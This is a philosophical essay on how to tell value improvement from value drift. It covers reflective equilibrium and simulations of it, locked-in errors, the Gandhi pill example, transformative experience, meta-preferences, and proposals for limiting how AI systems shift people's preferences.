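The same change could be drift for somebody else. Suppose a persuasive friend talks the person with the swapped weights, whose own reflection leads them to keep the bystander verdict, into accepting the principle and reversing that verdict. If they then reflect from this new position, they will stay there, so their idealised values, which used to permit the bystander to divert the trolley, now forbid it. Two people can therefore start with identical verdicts and make identical changes, yet one improves and the other drifts because they weigh theory against conviction differently. These weights play much the same role as *a* and *b*, which set how far Giovanni let his standard and his verdict correct each other.

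Beisbart and colleagues don't say which weights are right, but they consider three answers: the method itself sets particular weights, the weights vary with the topic, or each person may choose their own. The third answer makes the method fit almost any way of thinking, but the method then gives little advice. In the trolley example, the person could make the reversal count as a correction by giving more weight to neat theories.

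The result also depends on which principles the person has thought of. Suppose we add a fifth sentence: one may redirect an existing threat towards fewer people but may not create a new threat to save more. It implies all three of the original verdicts. With the first set of weights, the person adopts it as their theory, keeps the bystander verdict, rejects the original principle and reaches a perfect score of 1. The earlier reversal, which looked like a correction, now looks like the result of considering too few principles. This is a good reason to prefer a wide equilibrium, in which the person looks for rival principles before giving up a firm judgement. It is also a reason for caution, since nobody can be sure they have considered every relevant principle.

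The new principle could be false despite its perfect score. A realist will say that there is a fact about whether the bystander may divert the trolley, and that *Z* measures only how well the person's opinions fit together and how many of the old ones survive. Brandt complained that methods of this kind don't guarantee true conclusions. *Intuitionism, Reliability and Reflective Equilibrium* doesn't try to provide that guarantee, but argues that reflective equilibrium is the only method that leads people to rational moral beliefs. If that is right, the person who reverses the verdict may be rational to do so but still mistaken.

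### Finding idealised values or defining them

Reflective equilibrium can play two roles in an account of idealised values. It can be a method for discovering them, though a fallible one, when something else determines what they are, such as Firth's ideal observer or what a fully informed version of the person would want. It can also define them, so that a person's idealised values are the ones they would hold on reaching equilibrium.

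On the first view, Giovanni can reach equilibrium and still be wrong about his idealised values, so he has reason to keep checking his result against other evidence, for example by starting again with different cases. His equilibrium gives him some evidence about whether his change of mind was an improvement, but doesn't settle the question. On the second view, he can't be wrong about his idealised values once he reaches equilibrium. He can make mistakes along the way, by overlooking an implication or stopping too early, but a sound step towards the equilibrium can't take him away from his idealised values. This suits the idealising subjectivist, but it also means that the method's details, including the weights and the list of principles, partly determine what those values are.

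Anyone who takes the second view still has to choose what "the equilibrium" means. Beisbart and colleagues distinguish the process of adjustment from the state it aims at, and ask which of them justifies a person's beliefs. Either the steps are only a means to a good state, or following the right steps is what matters, wherever they lead. The trolley example shows that the two answers can lead to different conclusions about someone's values.

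Suppose the person starts again from the original four sentences, but account now has a weight of 0.70, systematicity 0.20 and faithfulness 0.10. Because systematicity counts for less, their first theory is the three verdicts taken as separate principles. They then reject the fourth sentence because the bystander verdict implies that it is false. Their commitments now match their theory exactly, and *Z* is 0.95. Changing only the theory or only the commitments would not raise this score, so they stop with the bystander verdict intact.

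The best state is still the one the first person reached. With the new weights, accepting the principle and reversing the bystander verdict would score about 0.994, but the person would have to change their theory and commitments together, and the rules allow them to change only one at a time. If the best state defines their idealised values, they are still mistaken about the bystander, and someone who persuaded them to reverse the verdict would be helping them. The same persuasion would be drift if the end of the process defines their idealised values, because they would then have no mistake to correct.

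## When does reflective equilibrium lock mistakes in?

The person who stopped at 0.95 has *got stuck*, meaning that their reflection has ended at a fixed point even though their own standard scores another state higher, at about 0.994. If the best-scoring state defines their idealised values, their verdict about the bystander is a *locked-in error*, a mistake that further reflection no longer removes.

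A mistake can also become permanent because the standard for judging it changes to fit it. Suppose that, years later, the same person has forgotten how they reached their opinions and starts reflecting again from their present ones. Faithfulness now measures how well they keep to these opinions, which include rejecting the principle that one must let the five die. Accepting the principle and reversing the bystander verdict would now mean giving up two opinions instead of one, so the score for doing so drops to 0.975. Suppose they also come to care less about neat theories and more about keeping their convictions. The weight on systematicity falls from 0.20 to 0.05, the weight on faithfulness rises from 0.10 to 0.25, and the weight on account stays at 0.70.

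| Standard | Keep the verdict | Reverse it and accept the principle |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.950 | 0.994 |
| Faithfulness to present opinions | 0.950 | 0.975 |
| Faithfulness to present opinions, new weights | 0.988 | 0.938 |

The state they are in now scores higher than any other by the last of these standards, so even someone who could compare every combination of theory and commitments would keep it. The verdict is still a mistake by the original standard, but the person no longer uses that standard. We can call this a *shifted standard*. It is value drift in the strict sense because it changes what the person would count as best on reflection, whereas people can get stuck without any drift.

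Whether an equilibrium locks anything in also depends on how final it is. A commenter on LessWrong noted in *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"* that philosophers usually mean a temporary agreement among a person's judgements that new considerations may upset. Many people on the site mean a final state, such as the one reached after considering every possible moral argument. If the equilibrium is temporary, the right argument may still correct a mistake in it. For example, the person who gave up the bystander verdict would have kept it if they had thought of the principle about redirecting threats. Critics of reflective equilibrium worry that some mistakes would survive any argument.

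### Starting with the wrong convictions

Richard Brandt objected that nobody has given a reason to think people's initial confidence in a moral judgement matches its credibility. When two judgements conflict, people often give up the one they are less confident in. A man who is certain of a prejudice and only half sure of his sympathies may therefore reach a coherent view by giving up the sympathies.

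Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath illustrated the problem with the example of a person whose considered judgement is that morality requires killing at random. He may be calm and well informed, and have nothing to gain, so the usual definition of a considered judgement doesn't exclude his. They concluded that reflection should start only from judgements a person is justified in holding.

The killer's standard may have fitted his conviction from the beginning, so he needn't have got stuck and his standard needn't have shifted. He is still in much the same position as someone whose standard has shifted, because he can reflect as long as he likes without finding anything wrong. An idealising subjectivist who defines a person's values by that person's equilibrium can't even say that the killer is mistaken about his own values.

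The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who defends reflective equilibrium, replies that its justifying force comes from the process, in which people learn more about their judgements and perhaps modify them. The killer would have to look for a principle that explains why anybody should die at random, and fit it to everything else he believes about harm and persons. This reply deals with errors that survive only because the person stopped reflecting too early. It doesn't help if the killer is surer of his duty to kill than of anything that conflicts with it, because he can then restore coherence by giving up the conflicting beliefs.

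Carl Knight compares such a person to a scientist with an unshakeable commitment to creationism. The scientist may seem to follow scientific procedure and still reach unreasonable conclusions, and we don't blame science for that. But the scientist's critics can point to fossils, which exist whatever anyone believes. Realists think ethics has something comparable and subjectivists deny it, so the comparison is much more useful to a realist.

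The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends not screening out judgements in advance, because screening would require epistemic and moral criteria before reflection began, and those criteria might conflict with the theories that reflection later supported. According to Scanlon, we can grant that someone has searched conscientiously for equilibrium without granting that they are justified in accepting the result. So the rest of us needn't endorse the killer's principles, though this gives the killer no reason to doubt them.

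### A standard that drifts

David Copp objected that reflective equilibrium measures justification by a drifting standard. The method allows people to revise any of their judgements, so the same person can be in one equilibrium this year and another next year without learning any new facts.

Rawls had already allowed that the course of someone's reflection might affect where they end up, but he set the question aside. Knight replies that equilibria can drift while moral truths stay the same. A belief can become better justified as it comes to fit the rest of what someone thinks, even though the truth has not changed. If so, a realist can still say that a shift took someone further from the truth, although that person might never find out.

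A subjectivist who defines idealised values by the equilibrium a person reaches can't give this reply and has to say which equilibrium counts. The strict test for drift identifies the shift but doesn't show that the earlier end point was better.

When our equilibrium conflicts with someone else's, Scanlon suggests tracing both back to where they diverged, which might be a starting judgement, a later revision or the choice of principles to consider. At each point, we ask whether we decided better than the other person or should now change our minds. If neither side finds a bad step, he is willing to say that both views are equally justified.

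A person could compare their present self with an earlier self in the same way. This might well show them where their standard shifted, which the other replies can't do. But they would be judging each step by the standard they have now. For example, someone who has come to prize loyalty to old convictions will probably approve of that change.

### Convictions we evolved to have

Peter Singer objects to the kind of judgement that reflective equilibrium relies on. Most people think it wrong to push the heavy man but permissible to divert the trolley. Brain imaging by Joshua Greene and colleagues found more activity in areas associated with emotion when people considered personal cases like the push. Singer's explanation is that our ancestors faced violence at close quarters for a very long time, whereas nobody could kill by throwing a railway switch until recently. He sees no moral importance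 in that difference and concludes that moral theory shouldn't give such judgements a central role.

In the trolley example, the person gave up their verdict about the switch to keep a principle that also forbids the push. If Singer is right, they should have doubted their verdict about the push instead, so the state with the best score may rest on a mistake.

Folke Tersman offers two ways to accommodate Singer's argument without abandoning the method. People could tighten the definition of a considered judgement to exclude those that evolution has distorted, or they could include them and then revise them in the light of Singer's theory. Either could free someone who is stuck, because a theory about where a conviction came from may weaken it enough for the person to try a different view. But someone whose standard gives little weight to such theories can agree with Singer about the evolutionary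 history and still trust the conviction.

Singer complains that a method which absorbs every criticism in this way is close to vacuous. Scanlon accepts much of this complaint but thinks the method still rules out declaring a class of judgements justified before reflection begins, or excluding a class of considered judgements from reflection. This responds to the charge of emptiness, but it doesn't guarantee that someone who follows both rules will give the right considerations enough weight.

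### How often does reflection get stuck?

Unlike these arguments, simulations of the formal model can partly show how easily an error survives when someone follows the method perfectly.

Freivogel (2023), in *Virtuously Circular*, compares the possible combinations of theory and commitments to the squares of a chessboard. Someone who revises either the theory or the commitments, one at a time, can inspect only a single row or column before each move. One of his examples, with seven sentences, has 1,163 possible theories and 2,186 possible sets of commitments, or more than 2.5 million squares. People who search this way probably miss the best square on the board sometimes.

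Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, measured how often they do. They generated topics of six to nine sentences with random logical relations, varied the starting commitments and tried weights from 0.1 to 0.8. They tested the original model, a version that doesn't square the penalties, and two more in which a person can change their view on only one sentence at each step.

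| Version of the model | End points that are best states | Best states that reflection reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 49% |
| Penalties not squared | 73% | 33% |
| One sentence at a time, penalties squared | 33% | 27% |
| One sentence at a time, penalties not squared | 45% | 14% |

About a quarter of the original model's end points were cases of getting stuck. How often end points were best states depended heavily on the weights. With 0.1 on account, 0.8 on systematicity and 0.1 on faithfulness, 97 per cent were best states, compared with 31 per cent under the weights of the person who got stuck over the trolley. These percentages don't show how far below the best state the stuck agents ended up, because all end points below the best count the same.

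People probably revise their views gradually more often than they survey every possible theory, so the lower figures may be more relevant to them. In the one-sentence versions, the share of end points that were best states also fell as topics grew. The report's chapter *Summary* suggests letting the process go back and try other branches when it reaches a dead end, and warns against extrapolating to larger topics. For a 25-sentence reconstruction of Thomson's trolley article, the original model would have to compare roughly 850 billion sets of commitments at every revision.

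### Do different beginnings lead to the same end?

An agent in full reflective equilibrium isn't stuck, because no other state scores higher. Freivogel also ran simulations to test whether such agents agree. He generated 13,000 topics of seven sentences each and gave every topic two random sets of starting commitments, for 26,000 starting situations. All the agents had the same weights (0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness), which he chose because they tended to produce full equilibria.

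Of the 26,000 situations, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 10,440 of these led to exactly one. The other 3,181 could end in two or more, depending on how the agent happened to break ties. An agent could then reflect twice from the same opinions and weights and reach two different results, both as good as possible by its own standard.

Two agents with different starting points agreed much less often. In 2,444 pairs, each agent had just one possible result, but the two agents' results matched in only 648 of those pairs, or 27 per cent. So an agent could get the same answer every time it reflected from one starting point, but would have reached a different answer if it had started elsewhere.

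Requiring identical results is strict, so Freivogel also looked for weaker kinds of agreement. He called two sets of opinions compatible if one person could hold both without contradiction. Reflection raised the share of compatible pairs from 7 to 31 per cent. It made 27 per cent of the incompatible pairs compatible, but made 17 per cent of the compatible pairs incompatible. The average similarity of the agents' opinions, sentence by sentence, rose slightly. Part of the gain in compatibility may have come from agents removing contradictions from their own views, since a pair counted as incompatible whenever either agent's opinions were inconsistent on their own.

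Some critics fear that people could use reflective equilibrium to justify any view by starting in the right place. To test this, Freivogel took 30 topics and started the process from every possible set of opinions. In a typical topic, about 870 starting points led to full equilibria, but only about 22 of those equilibria were different. Reflection therefore eliminated most positions. Yet in all 30 topics, every sentence appeared in at least one full equilibrium, and so did its negation.

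This result is troubling for a realist, because if each sentence is either true or false, some of these agents have accepted a falsehood even though they reached the best state their standard allows. Freivogel is less worried, because he presumes that the different equilibria result from differences in the agents' situations, such as their starting commitments. Only 8 of 30,879 individual starting situations had several end points that between them covered every sentence and its negation. He adds that people who discover such disagreement should reconsider their views, which the agents in the model can't do.

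Critics who call the method too conservative make a related complaint, "garbage in, garbage out". In *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, Freivogel compared the model with two deliberately unambitious procedures across 11,250 set-ups. One finds the smallest set of principles behind the initial commitments and adjusts the commitments to match. The other keeps the initial commitments if they are consistent and otherwise drops one at random. He measured how far agents moved from their initial commitments, whether they kept their inconsistencies, and how simple their principles were.

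Freivogel tried two sets of weights. With one, the model did worse than the unambitious procedures on movement and inconsistency, and with the other it did better. The model generally did well when account and systematicity had a lot of weight. He concludes that reflective equilibrium isn't too conservative, but his results support this only for suitable weights. A person who moves far from their starting opinions also hasn't necessarily corrected them, since some of the opinions they abandoned may have been true.

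### One case at a time

Agents in these simulations know every sentence from the start, whereas people usually meet hard cases one after another. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models communities of ten agents who also meet cases one at a time. Each case is a string of yes or no answers about its features, such as YYYN. An agent's rule consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is the largest share of features on which another case can differ from the central one and still fall under the rule.

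Some cases come with an intuition that the agent should accept or reject them. When an intuition conflicts with the rule, the agent can change the central case, change the tolerance, suppress the intuition or postpone the case. It never reopens a case it has already judged. The modellers chose this restriction to ensure that every agent would reach equilibrium, but it also makes early verdicts constrain all later ones.

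Suppose two agents share the central case YYYN and a rule that accepts any case differing from the central case in at most one of its four features. They meet NYYY, which both feel they should accept, although it differs from YYYN in two features. One agent changes its central case to YYYY and the other to NYYN, and either change brings NYYY within the rule. The next case is YYYY, about which neither has an intuition. The first agent accepts it, but the second rejects it because it differs from NYYN in two features. Neither will reconsider, so they can no longer reach the same equilibrium, even though both followed the method and had the same intuitions.

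When the agents started with a variety of rules, communities of ten ended with close to ten different equilibria on average. Agents who started with the same rule diverged less, but they diverged more as they had intuitions about more cases, because each conflict gave them another choice. Communities came close to full agreement when the agents had the same starting rule, ranking of features, way of handling conflicts, number of intuitions and order of cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think it would be extremely surprising if real people had so much in common.

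They also tried giving the intuitions a pattern, so that only cases with a certain feature could seem acceptable. This reduced divergence only when the agents had intuitions about few cases. Some agents that preferred to change their tolerance met a run of cases that seemed unacceptable, and became so strict that they accepted no cases. Such an agent is in perfect equilibrium, although its rule excludes even its own central case.

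Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2015 that the order and framing of cases also influenced professional philosophers' judgements, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. Defenders of wide equilibrium reply that people can learn about such effects from psychology and compensate for them. That is reasonable, but people can know that order influenced a verdict without knowing which order would have led to the right verdict. Giovanni could learn that he ends at 0.72 when he corrects his verdict first and at 0.69 when he starts with his standard, and still not know which figure to trust.

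The study shows that order can sway a judgement, but not that it would permanently change someone's values. A philosopher might notice the inconsistency a week later and correct it. A mistake gets locked in only if the early verdict influences later ones, as it does in the simulated communities.

### What random sentences can show about people

The simulations show that agents can follow the method without error and still get stuck, or start from the same opinions and end up with different ones. Two agents can both reach full equilibrium while one accepts a sentence that the other rejects. This refutes the claim that the method by itself guarantees a unique result. The simulations also show which features of the process make these outcomes more likely in the model, such as the weights and the number of conflicts an agent has to settle.

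The simulations can't show that 27 per cent of people would agree after ideal reflection. Their random starting points probably exaggerate human disagreement, because people share much of their biology and often their upbringing. But human values involve far more than seven sentences, which leaves more room for ties and dead ends. People also talk to one another, unlike the simulated agents. It is hard to say what the net effect of these differences would be.

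Random sentences also have no content, so no fact about the world makes one more credible than another. Freivogel notes that the formal model leaves out independent credibility, the support a commitment has apart from its fit with everything else. Brandt asked whether people's first convictions have any such support, so these simulations can't be used to answer his question. They also can't show whether agents who agree have converged on the truth or on the same mistake. Freivogel and Cacean don't even draw a general conclusion about how well the versions of the model perform, because the results depend so heavily on the set-up.

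### Safeguards and what they cost

Someone worried about locking in a mistake could reflect from several starting points. A man might set aside his conviction that family comes first, work through his other judgements, and see whether he returns to it. Freivogel's results suggest that this is a much better check than repeating the same reflection, which will often give the same answer whether or not the starting point was sound. This check takes time, though, and different answers would show only that the conviction depends on his starting point. A subjectivist may also say that reflection which leaves out the man's devotion to his family doesn't reveal his values.

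Varying the order of cases and reopening old verdicts would protect against some of the accidents that separated the two agents with the same intuitions. But people can't forget the cases they have already considered, so they can't start afresh on a second pass. If they keep reopening verdicts, they may also never finish. Baumgaertner and Lassiter forbade their agents to reopen cases, which guaranteed that the agents would settle.

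A person who suspects they are stuck can try changing their principles and verdicts together, by asking what they would think about a whole range of cases if they accepted a rival view. This kind of change would have freed the person at 0.95. This is practical for a few well-developed rival views, but nobody could try every combination of principles and verdicts for a topic of realistic size.

Giving less weight to initial commitments also helps in some respects. In one set of Freivogel's simulations, an average of 74 per cent of the end points that were best states were also full equilibria when account outweighed faithfulness, compared with 13 per cent when it didn't. But with less weight on faithfulness, the best states lie further from the person's original opinions and from one another, according to Freivogel and Cacean. The person is then less likely to preserve an old prejudice, but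 has less to help them choose among very different views. If they give faithfulness no weight, a monstrous principle can score as well as a decent one. And if the weights help to determine someone's idealised values, lowering one as a precaution may itself be drift.

None of these checks reliably exposes a shifted standard, because the person uses the same standard to judge the results. The person needs to compare their judgements with those of somebody whose standard hasn't shifted in the same way. Scanlon and Tersman both advise people to treat known disagreement as a reason to re-examine their views, which could prompt even the random killer to ask why nobody shares his. But other people can also mislead. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that agents who told each other their rules and verdicts would agree sooner, especially if some had more influence than others. An influential agent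 with a mistaken rule could bring about that agreement just as well.

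## How can a person tell improvement from drift?

To test directly whether a change in their values was an improvement, a person would have to complete the idealisation procedure twice, once from their old values and once from their new ones, and compare the results. Nobody can do this in practice, so they can only look for signs, such as whether they approved of the change or how it came about. A sign is useful if it appears much more often when values have improved than when they have drifted.

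### Approval beforehand

While he still held his contradictory views, Giovanni would have thanked someone for pointing out the contradiction. It is natural to count such prior approval in a change's favour, and to be suspicious of a change that would have horrified the person beforehand.

A story in Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) raises a problem for this sign. Gandhi refuses $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. He accepts $1 million for a pill that lowers his reluctance to murder by 1 per cent, since he would be almost as peaceful as before and could give the money to charity. Perhaps he decides that five pills are the most he can safely take. But after five pills he has only 95 per cent of his original reluctance, so he cares slightly less about pacifism, and 90 per cent seems fine to him.

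Suppose that at every stage Gandhi is comfortable with a successor up to five points more murderous than himself, but no more. He will then keep taking pills until he has taken 100, earned $100 million and lost all his reluctance to murder. He approved of every pill when he took it, yet he ends up as the murderer he refused to become at the start.

We can fix the sign by asking the original Gandhi about the whole series of pills. Alexander's solution has the same effect. Gandhi swears to stop at five pills, or gives his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after the game theorist's term for an arbitrary point that people treat as special. The 95 per cent Gandhi would like to set a new limit at 90 per cent, so the first limit holds only because the original Gandhi made it binding.

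The original Gandhi approves of the first five pills as part of a trade in which he loses a little pacifism and a charity gains $5 million. His approval of the trade doesn't make the change in his values an improvement. Unless idealisation would undo the pills' effect, each pill causes a small drift that he has accepted in exchange for the money.

Disapproval can mislead too. If someone had told Alfred only that he would soon stop caring about Doggo, he would have tried to prevent it. He would have approved if he had known the reason, which was that Doggo was a robot, but learning that would itself have made him stop caring. People can judge a change accurately before it happens only if they can understand it without going through it.

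### Approval afterwards

Alexander tells a second story, about playing the computer game Civilization on a work night. He means to stop at midnight. At midnight, he cares a great deal about playing for ten more minutes and hardly at all about losing ten minutes of sleep, so he plays until 12:10. He keeps reasoning this way and is still playing at sunrise. Like Gandhi, he approves of each step, but he will be miserable at work and wish he had stopped. He can recognise his mistake once the urge to play passes, but Gandhi can't, because the pills have a lasting effect on him.

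Two of Carlsmith's examples involve lasting changes. In one, an altruist learns that a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to him. The book contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. He might think of reading it as brainwashing or as a way to discover a more compelling way to live, and he knows he would hold the second opinion afterward.

In the other example, people who spend time in a machine that produces bliss come to regard the experience as the highest good. The machine gives their brains very strong reward signals of the same kind as those from travel, good food or love. It would also convert people who now care more about other things than about pleasure. They would be equally enthusiastic whether they had learned how good these experiences are for them or had acquired an addiction they were glad to have.

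More witnesses don't help if all of them have been through the same change. In her talk *The Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines a one-time chance to become a vampire who drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All your friends and relatives have done it, and they tell you it's amazing. They would say this whether being a vampire is wonderful or becoming one simply makes people love it.

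Being glad of a change in one's values may be only weak evidence that they improved. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95 per cent of people whose values improve are later glad of the change, as are 90 per cent of those whose values drift, and that the rest regret it. Someone who thought improvement and drift equally likely should raise the probability of improvement to only about 51 per cent if they are glad of the change, but lower it to about 33 per cent if they regret it. On these figures, regret is much stronger evidence of drift than approval is of improvement.

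Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, turn approval afterwards into a measure, as part of a proposal for limiting how AI systems change people's preferences. They write τ for a whole course of events and θ<sub>*T*</sub> for the person's preferences at the end of it. Their measure of reflective endorsement is

*J*<sub>refl</sub>(τ) = *D*<sub>refl</sub>(τ; θ<sub>*T*</sub>),

where *D*<sub>refl</sub> is high if the person, judging by their final preferences, would rather that events had gone differently in some readily available way. A course of events passes if the score stays below a chosen tolerance.

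Suppose that if the altruist never reads the novel, he ends up slightly sorry that he didn't give more and scores 0.2, but if he reads it, he becomes a contented egoist and scores zero. With a tolerance of 0.1, the conversion passes and the life he would otherwise have led fails. The events are judged by the final preferences that they produce, so a course of events can pass by changing those preferences.

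This measure is one of Kanwal and Tran's five constraints. Another, bounded influence, limits how far a system may move someone's expected preferences from where they would be under a baseline policy. If the baseline is no pills and the limit is five points, this constraint stops Gandhi after the fifth pill, just as the fence does. It might also rule out the novel. But the limit depends on the size of a change, not on whether the change corrects anything. Alfred's feelings about Doggo end up very far from where they would be if he had stayed ignorant, so a strict limit could keep him from learning the truth.

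Kanwal and Tran accept that how people would be if left alone is a poor baseline when their existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. They say somebody still has to decide which changes count as improvements.

### Would any message have worked?

Carlsmith also considers a warning sign that doesn't depend on anyone's approval, namely that a method of persuasion would have worked whatever its message. This explains what is wrong with an orator or a pattern of pixels that could convince people of anything. Their new values come from the orator's skill or the pattern's effect on their brains, and any reasons in the speech made no difference.

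But people form some of their most important attachments in a similar way. A woman who loves her home town and her family would have loved a different town and family if she had grown up with them, and few people would conclude that her love is suspect.

We might reply that she had a general disposition to love whoever raised her, so her upbringing determined only whom she loved. This resembles Alfred's case, in which a fixed way of responding to the facts produced a new attitude when he learned them. But the orator's audience also had a general disposition, which was to believe whatever a fiery speaker told them. To separate the cases, we have to say that the woman would stand by her disposition on reflection and that the audience would not. That seems likely, but it is a judgement about their idealised values, which the sign was supposed to help us find.

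The sign also misses influences that work because of their content. Carlsmith worries that some ideas might take over a mind this way. The novel he describes may be an example, since we couldn't expect it to convert the same readers if it promoted kindness instead of egoism. Realists, at least, have a clear reason to distrust persuasion that works with any message, because it would lead people to falsehoods as easily as to truths. Someone who denies that there are independent truths about value needs a different reason to distrust it.

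### Repairing an error or omission

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, want AI systems and institutions to be able to distinguish a change of values that people would endorse on reflection from deterioration under outside pressure. They suggest looking at how the new value relates to the old one. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they count the new value as an improvement if it addresses an error or omission in the old one. They also draw on Ruth Chang's suggestion that when two values conflict, as honesty and tact often do, a person may find a more comprehensive value, such as respect for the people they are talking to, that explains when each should come first.

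*Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) gives the example of Clara, who used to think that honesty meant not knowingly saying anything false. She later came to think that it also forbids deceiving people by other means, including with true statements. If she already felt uneasy about misleading someone with a carefully chosen truth, her old rule had left out something she cared about, and the new rule includes it.

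Telling improvement from drift is hard because converts can nearly always describe their old values as incomplete. The altruist who reads the novel may say that he had left himself out, and he may be right if he had worn himself out for others and never asked whether he mattered too. But someone who has neglected his own interests only needs to give them some weight, not stop caring about everyone else.

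So the sign is more reliable when the person can recognise the omission by the standards they had before the change, and when the new value does no more than fill the gap. These restrictions don't always settle which new value is correct, because several may fill the same gap. Ammann points out that Clara could have developed her idea of honesty in other directions, for example by deciding whether white lies are acceptable or whether it matters if people are honest out of duty or out of virtue.

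Comprehensiveness is even easier to fake. A man who believes his teacher is never wrong can resolve any conflict between honesty and tact by asking what the teacher would prefer. The rule "please the teacher" covers more cases than either value did and always settles which takes priority, but it doesn't explain why honesty or tact mattered.

Edelman and colleagues also describe a method that three of the project's researchers had developed earlier for collecting people's judgements about such improvements. A language model interviews people about difficult questions, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Participants then judge whether someone becomes wiser by moving from one value to another in a particular situation. Among a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own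 value didn't win. This is good evidence that people will accept the method, but participants could all be wrong about who has become wiser even if the process is fair.

### The quality of the process

In the next post of her series, Ammann looks at how people come to value something, rather than at what they value. She compares three people who all end up loving jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects that he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening carefully until he appreciates the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members love it. Finley has no particular opinion about jazz until a recommendation algorithm shows Finley one jazz video after another, and within a few weeks Finley is obsessed.

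Most people would find Daniel's change acceptable and Elsa's objectionable, and the difference can't be the love of jazz itself. Ammann proposes that a change is legitimate to the extent that the person directs it and can slow, stop or redirect it along the way. Finley's case falls in between. Nobody forced Finley to watch the videos, but the company's interests shaped which ones Finley saw, and such platforms can encourage compulsive use. Ammann calls her proposal a starting point and would like to test it on parenting and education, which will be hard tests because small children direct very little of their own upbringing.

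A reader objected that some acceptable changes don't allow anyone to turn back halfway, just as a person crossing a hanging bridge might have to keep going to avoid injury. Ammann agreed that the objection had merit and that her criterion would sometimes rule out changes that are good from several points of view, such as pressing a button that made everyone peaceful. She kept the criterion because she feared that giving up on legitimacy would risk much worse outcomes.

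The Gandhi example poses the opposite problem. Nobody deceives him or forces him to take the pills, and he can stop after any of them, but he loses the wish to. Ammann could reply that people direct a change only while they still care about where it leads, which would exclude the later pills. But then we need to know how much of what the original Gandhi cared about must survive in the man who is deciding, and we can't work that out from the quality of the process alone.

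Her criterion does identify something important, which is that the cult wronged Elsa whatever Elsa's idealised values were. But if Elsa would have come to love jazz on reflection anyway, the cult improved her values by an illegitimate method. The way a person's values change is still some evidence about drift, because a person who can pause and reconsider has more chances to notice that a change conflicts with other things they care about.

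### Preferences about preferences

Harriet's wish to be rid of her spite is what Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have. They also identify preference-change preferences, which are about how people come to have their preferences. A man might be happy to like classical music but object to someone using subliminal messages to make him like it. Franklin and colleagues think the two need separate attention because someone can come to have preferences they approve of through a process they object to.

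Meta-preferences are a good test of improvement for a person who has racist reactions and wants to lose them. If the reactions fade, that wish gives us a reason to call the change progress. The test works badly for the man who pities his struggling co-worker and wishes he were more hard-hearted, because his wish would give us the same reason to call losing his pity progress. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. This could protect the man's pity if it is strong enough, but not if he is determined to become hard.

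Franklin and colleagues also argue that the usual conditions for idealisation, such as full information and plenty of time to think, are themselves meta-preferences. They cite research in which emotional decisions were more consistent than unemotional ones, and some people feel that their true preferences emerge in the emotional parts of their lives. If this argument is right, someone who trusts calm reflection and someone who trusts strong feeling may need different tests for drift.

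An influence can also change both a person's preferences and her meta-preferences. If the cult teaches Elsa to love jazz and to be grateful for its methods, her new love of jazz will satisfy her new meta-preferences, so we have to judge the change by the meta-preferences she had before she joined. Those may not cover the case, because few people have an opinion about how they would like to acquire a taste in music before someone tries to influence their taste.

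### Changes that no one can preview

Approval beforehand and older meta-preferences help most when a person can imagine what is coming. Paul has argued that people can't do this for some of life's largest decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, transformative experiences change a person in two ways. An epistemic transformation teaches them what something is like, which they could learn only by going through it. A personal transformation changes things such as their core preferences and goals.

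The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the first with durian, a strong-smelling fruit. Other people can tell a newcomer that it smells like dead rats, or that everyone either loves or despises it, but the newcomer still won't know what it tastes like or how much they will value it. Becoming a parent may cause both kinds of transformation, because people learn what it is like to have a child of their own and often come to care about different things.

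These two kinds of change bear on drift in different ways. Someone who tries durian and loves it has probably not drifted, because a procedure that vividly acquainted them with the fruit would have had the same result. A change in core preferences is more likely to alter what the person would value on reflection. Becoming a parent can cause both kinds of change, and then it is very hard to tell how much of the parent's love comes from understanding something they couldn't have understood before, and how much comes from the experience turning them into a different person. Trying parenthood for a while wouldn't help them separate the two, because the trial would also have both effects.

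Transformative experiences can change people for better or worse. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Transformative Experiences* (2025) notes that war leaves some people much kinder and more generous and others much harsher and more callous. Randell (2023) argues in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience* that writers on decisions to transform have ignored the risks people take, which are that they may regret the choice, their values may change, or they may become someone they now find morally objectionable.

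A person can sometimes judge the last of Randell's risks in advance. A recruit doesn't know what combat is like, but he knows he doesn't want to become cruel. If he comes home cruel, he has good evidence against the change even if he no longer minds it. But suppose he becomes more serious about death, a change he had no opinion about beforehand. He may not be able to judge that change by his old values.

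### Is aspiration improvement or drift?

Agnes Callard thinks people have more control over such changes than this picture suggests. Her book *Aspiration* (2018) is about people who work to acquire a value they don't yet fully appreciate. Daniel does this when he listens to jazz because he suspects it is worth loving, though he doesn't love it yet. Callard calls his kind of reason proleptic, meaning it anticipates a better one. According to the bookseller Schweitzer Online's description of the book, aspirants admit that their reasons are defective versions of those they expect to grasp later.

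Callard also denies that people usually transform themselves in a single leap. Thomason's review *Aspiration* describes Callard's account of how people become parents. They imagine parenthood, read about it and watch how children behave, and deciding to go ahead is one step in a much longer process. The Philosophers' Magazine's review *Aspiration* contrasts this with theories on which a person decides to be changed and the transformation then happens on its own. If Callard is right, many people can check their progress as they go, which they couldn't do if they had to choose once and for all.

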